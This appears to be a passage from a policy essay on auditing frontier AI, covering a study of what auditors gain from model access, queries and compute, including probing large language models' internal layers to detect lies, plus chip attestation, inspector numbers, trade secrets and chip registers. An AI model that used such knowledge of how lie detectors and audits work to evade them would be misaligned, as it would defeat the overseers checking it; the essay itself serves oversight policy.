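Sorting incident reports well would help officials find serious incidents quickly, but only those that someone reports. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting in California. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the attack began during an evaluation. The Carnegie report calls on California to make sure that the government receives enough information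 about serious incidents, and to strengthen the evaluators who would do much of the verifying.

### What auditors need

Goyal and colleagues studied how much an auditor gains from three resources: access to a model's internal workings, data from asking the model more questions, and compute, measured by the size of the auditing neural network. They trained these networks for three tasks and varied the resources together.

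| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger auditing network |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal layers |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from data and compute |

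In some tasks, one resource can replace another, so a regulator might settle for asking many more questions if a company refuses to reveal a model's internals. But internal access mattered most in the second task, where the developer was trying to deceive the auditor. Extra questions are therefore a poor substitute when the regulator has reason to distrust the company's answers.

These experiments show what is possible in controlled conditions, where the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Two of the three tasks also used models far smaller than frontier models. Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, because a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

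Time and scope can limit an audit as much as access does. In the only outside investigation of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They still found missing and falsified records, but a fixed list of questions leaves little room to look for problems nobody suspected.

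Auditors need proof that they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation in a secure part of a chip that can confirm that the model's code and weights match those the developer trained or deployed. This would prevent the developer from submitting a safer substitute, but it wouldn't reveal a second model the developer never mentioned.

### Cost, trade secrets and security

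Evaluating the most advanced models requires expertise that few people have, and Virkkunen says it is getting harder as the models improve. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy organisation Pour Demain found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

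The EU could afford that, and 160 people could examine ten frontier developers closely even with many smaller providers to supervise. Shavit's few hundred inspectors would also cost little compared with the data centres they would monitor. Cost is a stronger objection to searching for small violations. At 10^24 FLOP, Shavit's method would need about 2,300 inspectors, and tracking the chips and equipping them with logging software would add to the cost.

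Companies also fear for their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues accept that even someone who can only query a model may be able to extract training data or copy some of its abilities. Access to its internal workings would expose more.

Engineers have partial answers. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors initially see only fingerprints, and owners could remove the storage from chips before sending them to a neutral site. Baker and colleagues describe *Confidential Computing*, in which a chip runs a program that both sides have approved and releases only the result. If the result is a single pass or fail, little else can leak. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software non-profit. But Baker and colleagues think existing versions can probably be hacked, so a company with valuable secrets has reason to hesitate.

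The objection is also weaker for completeness than for correctness. Checking that a developer trained a model as it claims may require the model's weights, code and data. Checking for hidden data centres mostly requires knowing who owns which chips and where they are. Baker and colleagues consider that information less sensitive, because a competitor can't use it to build a better model. Regulators could therefore ask for a full chip register before anyone has worked out how to inspect models confidentially.

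A chip register creates a security risk because an enemy could use it as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But both governments could deter an attack, so the precedent is less reassuring for a smaller country or a private company.

Monitoring devices are riskier still. A device that can read a chip's activity could help a spy, and one that can shut the chip down would give its controller power over a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices, that several parties approve any shutdown, and that monitoring be limited to large clusters. The last safeguard reduces coverage by leaving smaller clusters unmonitored.
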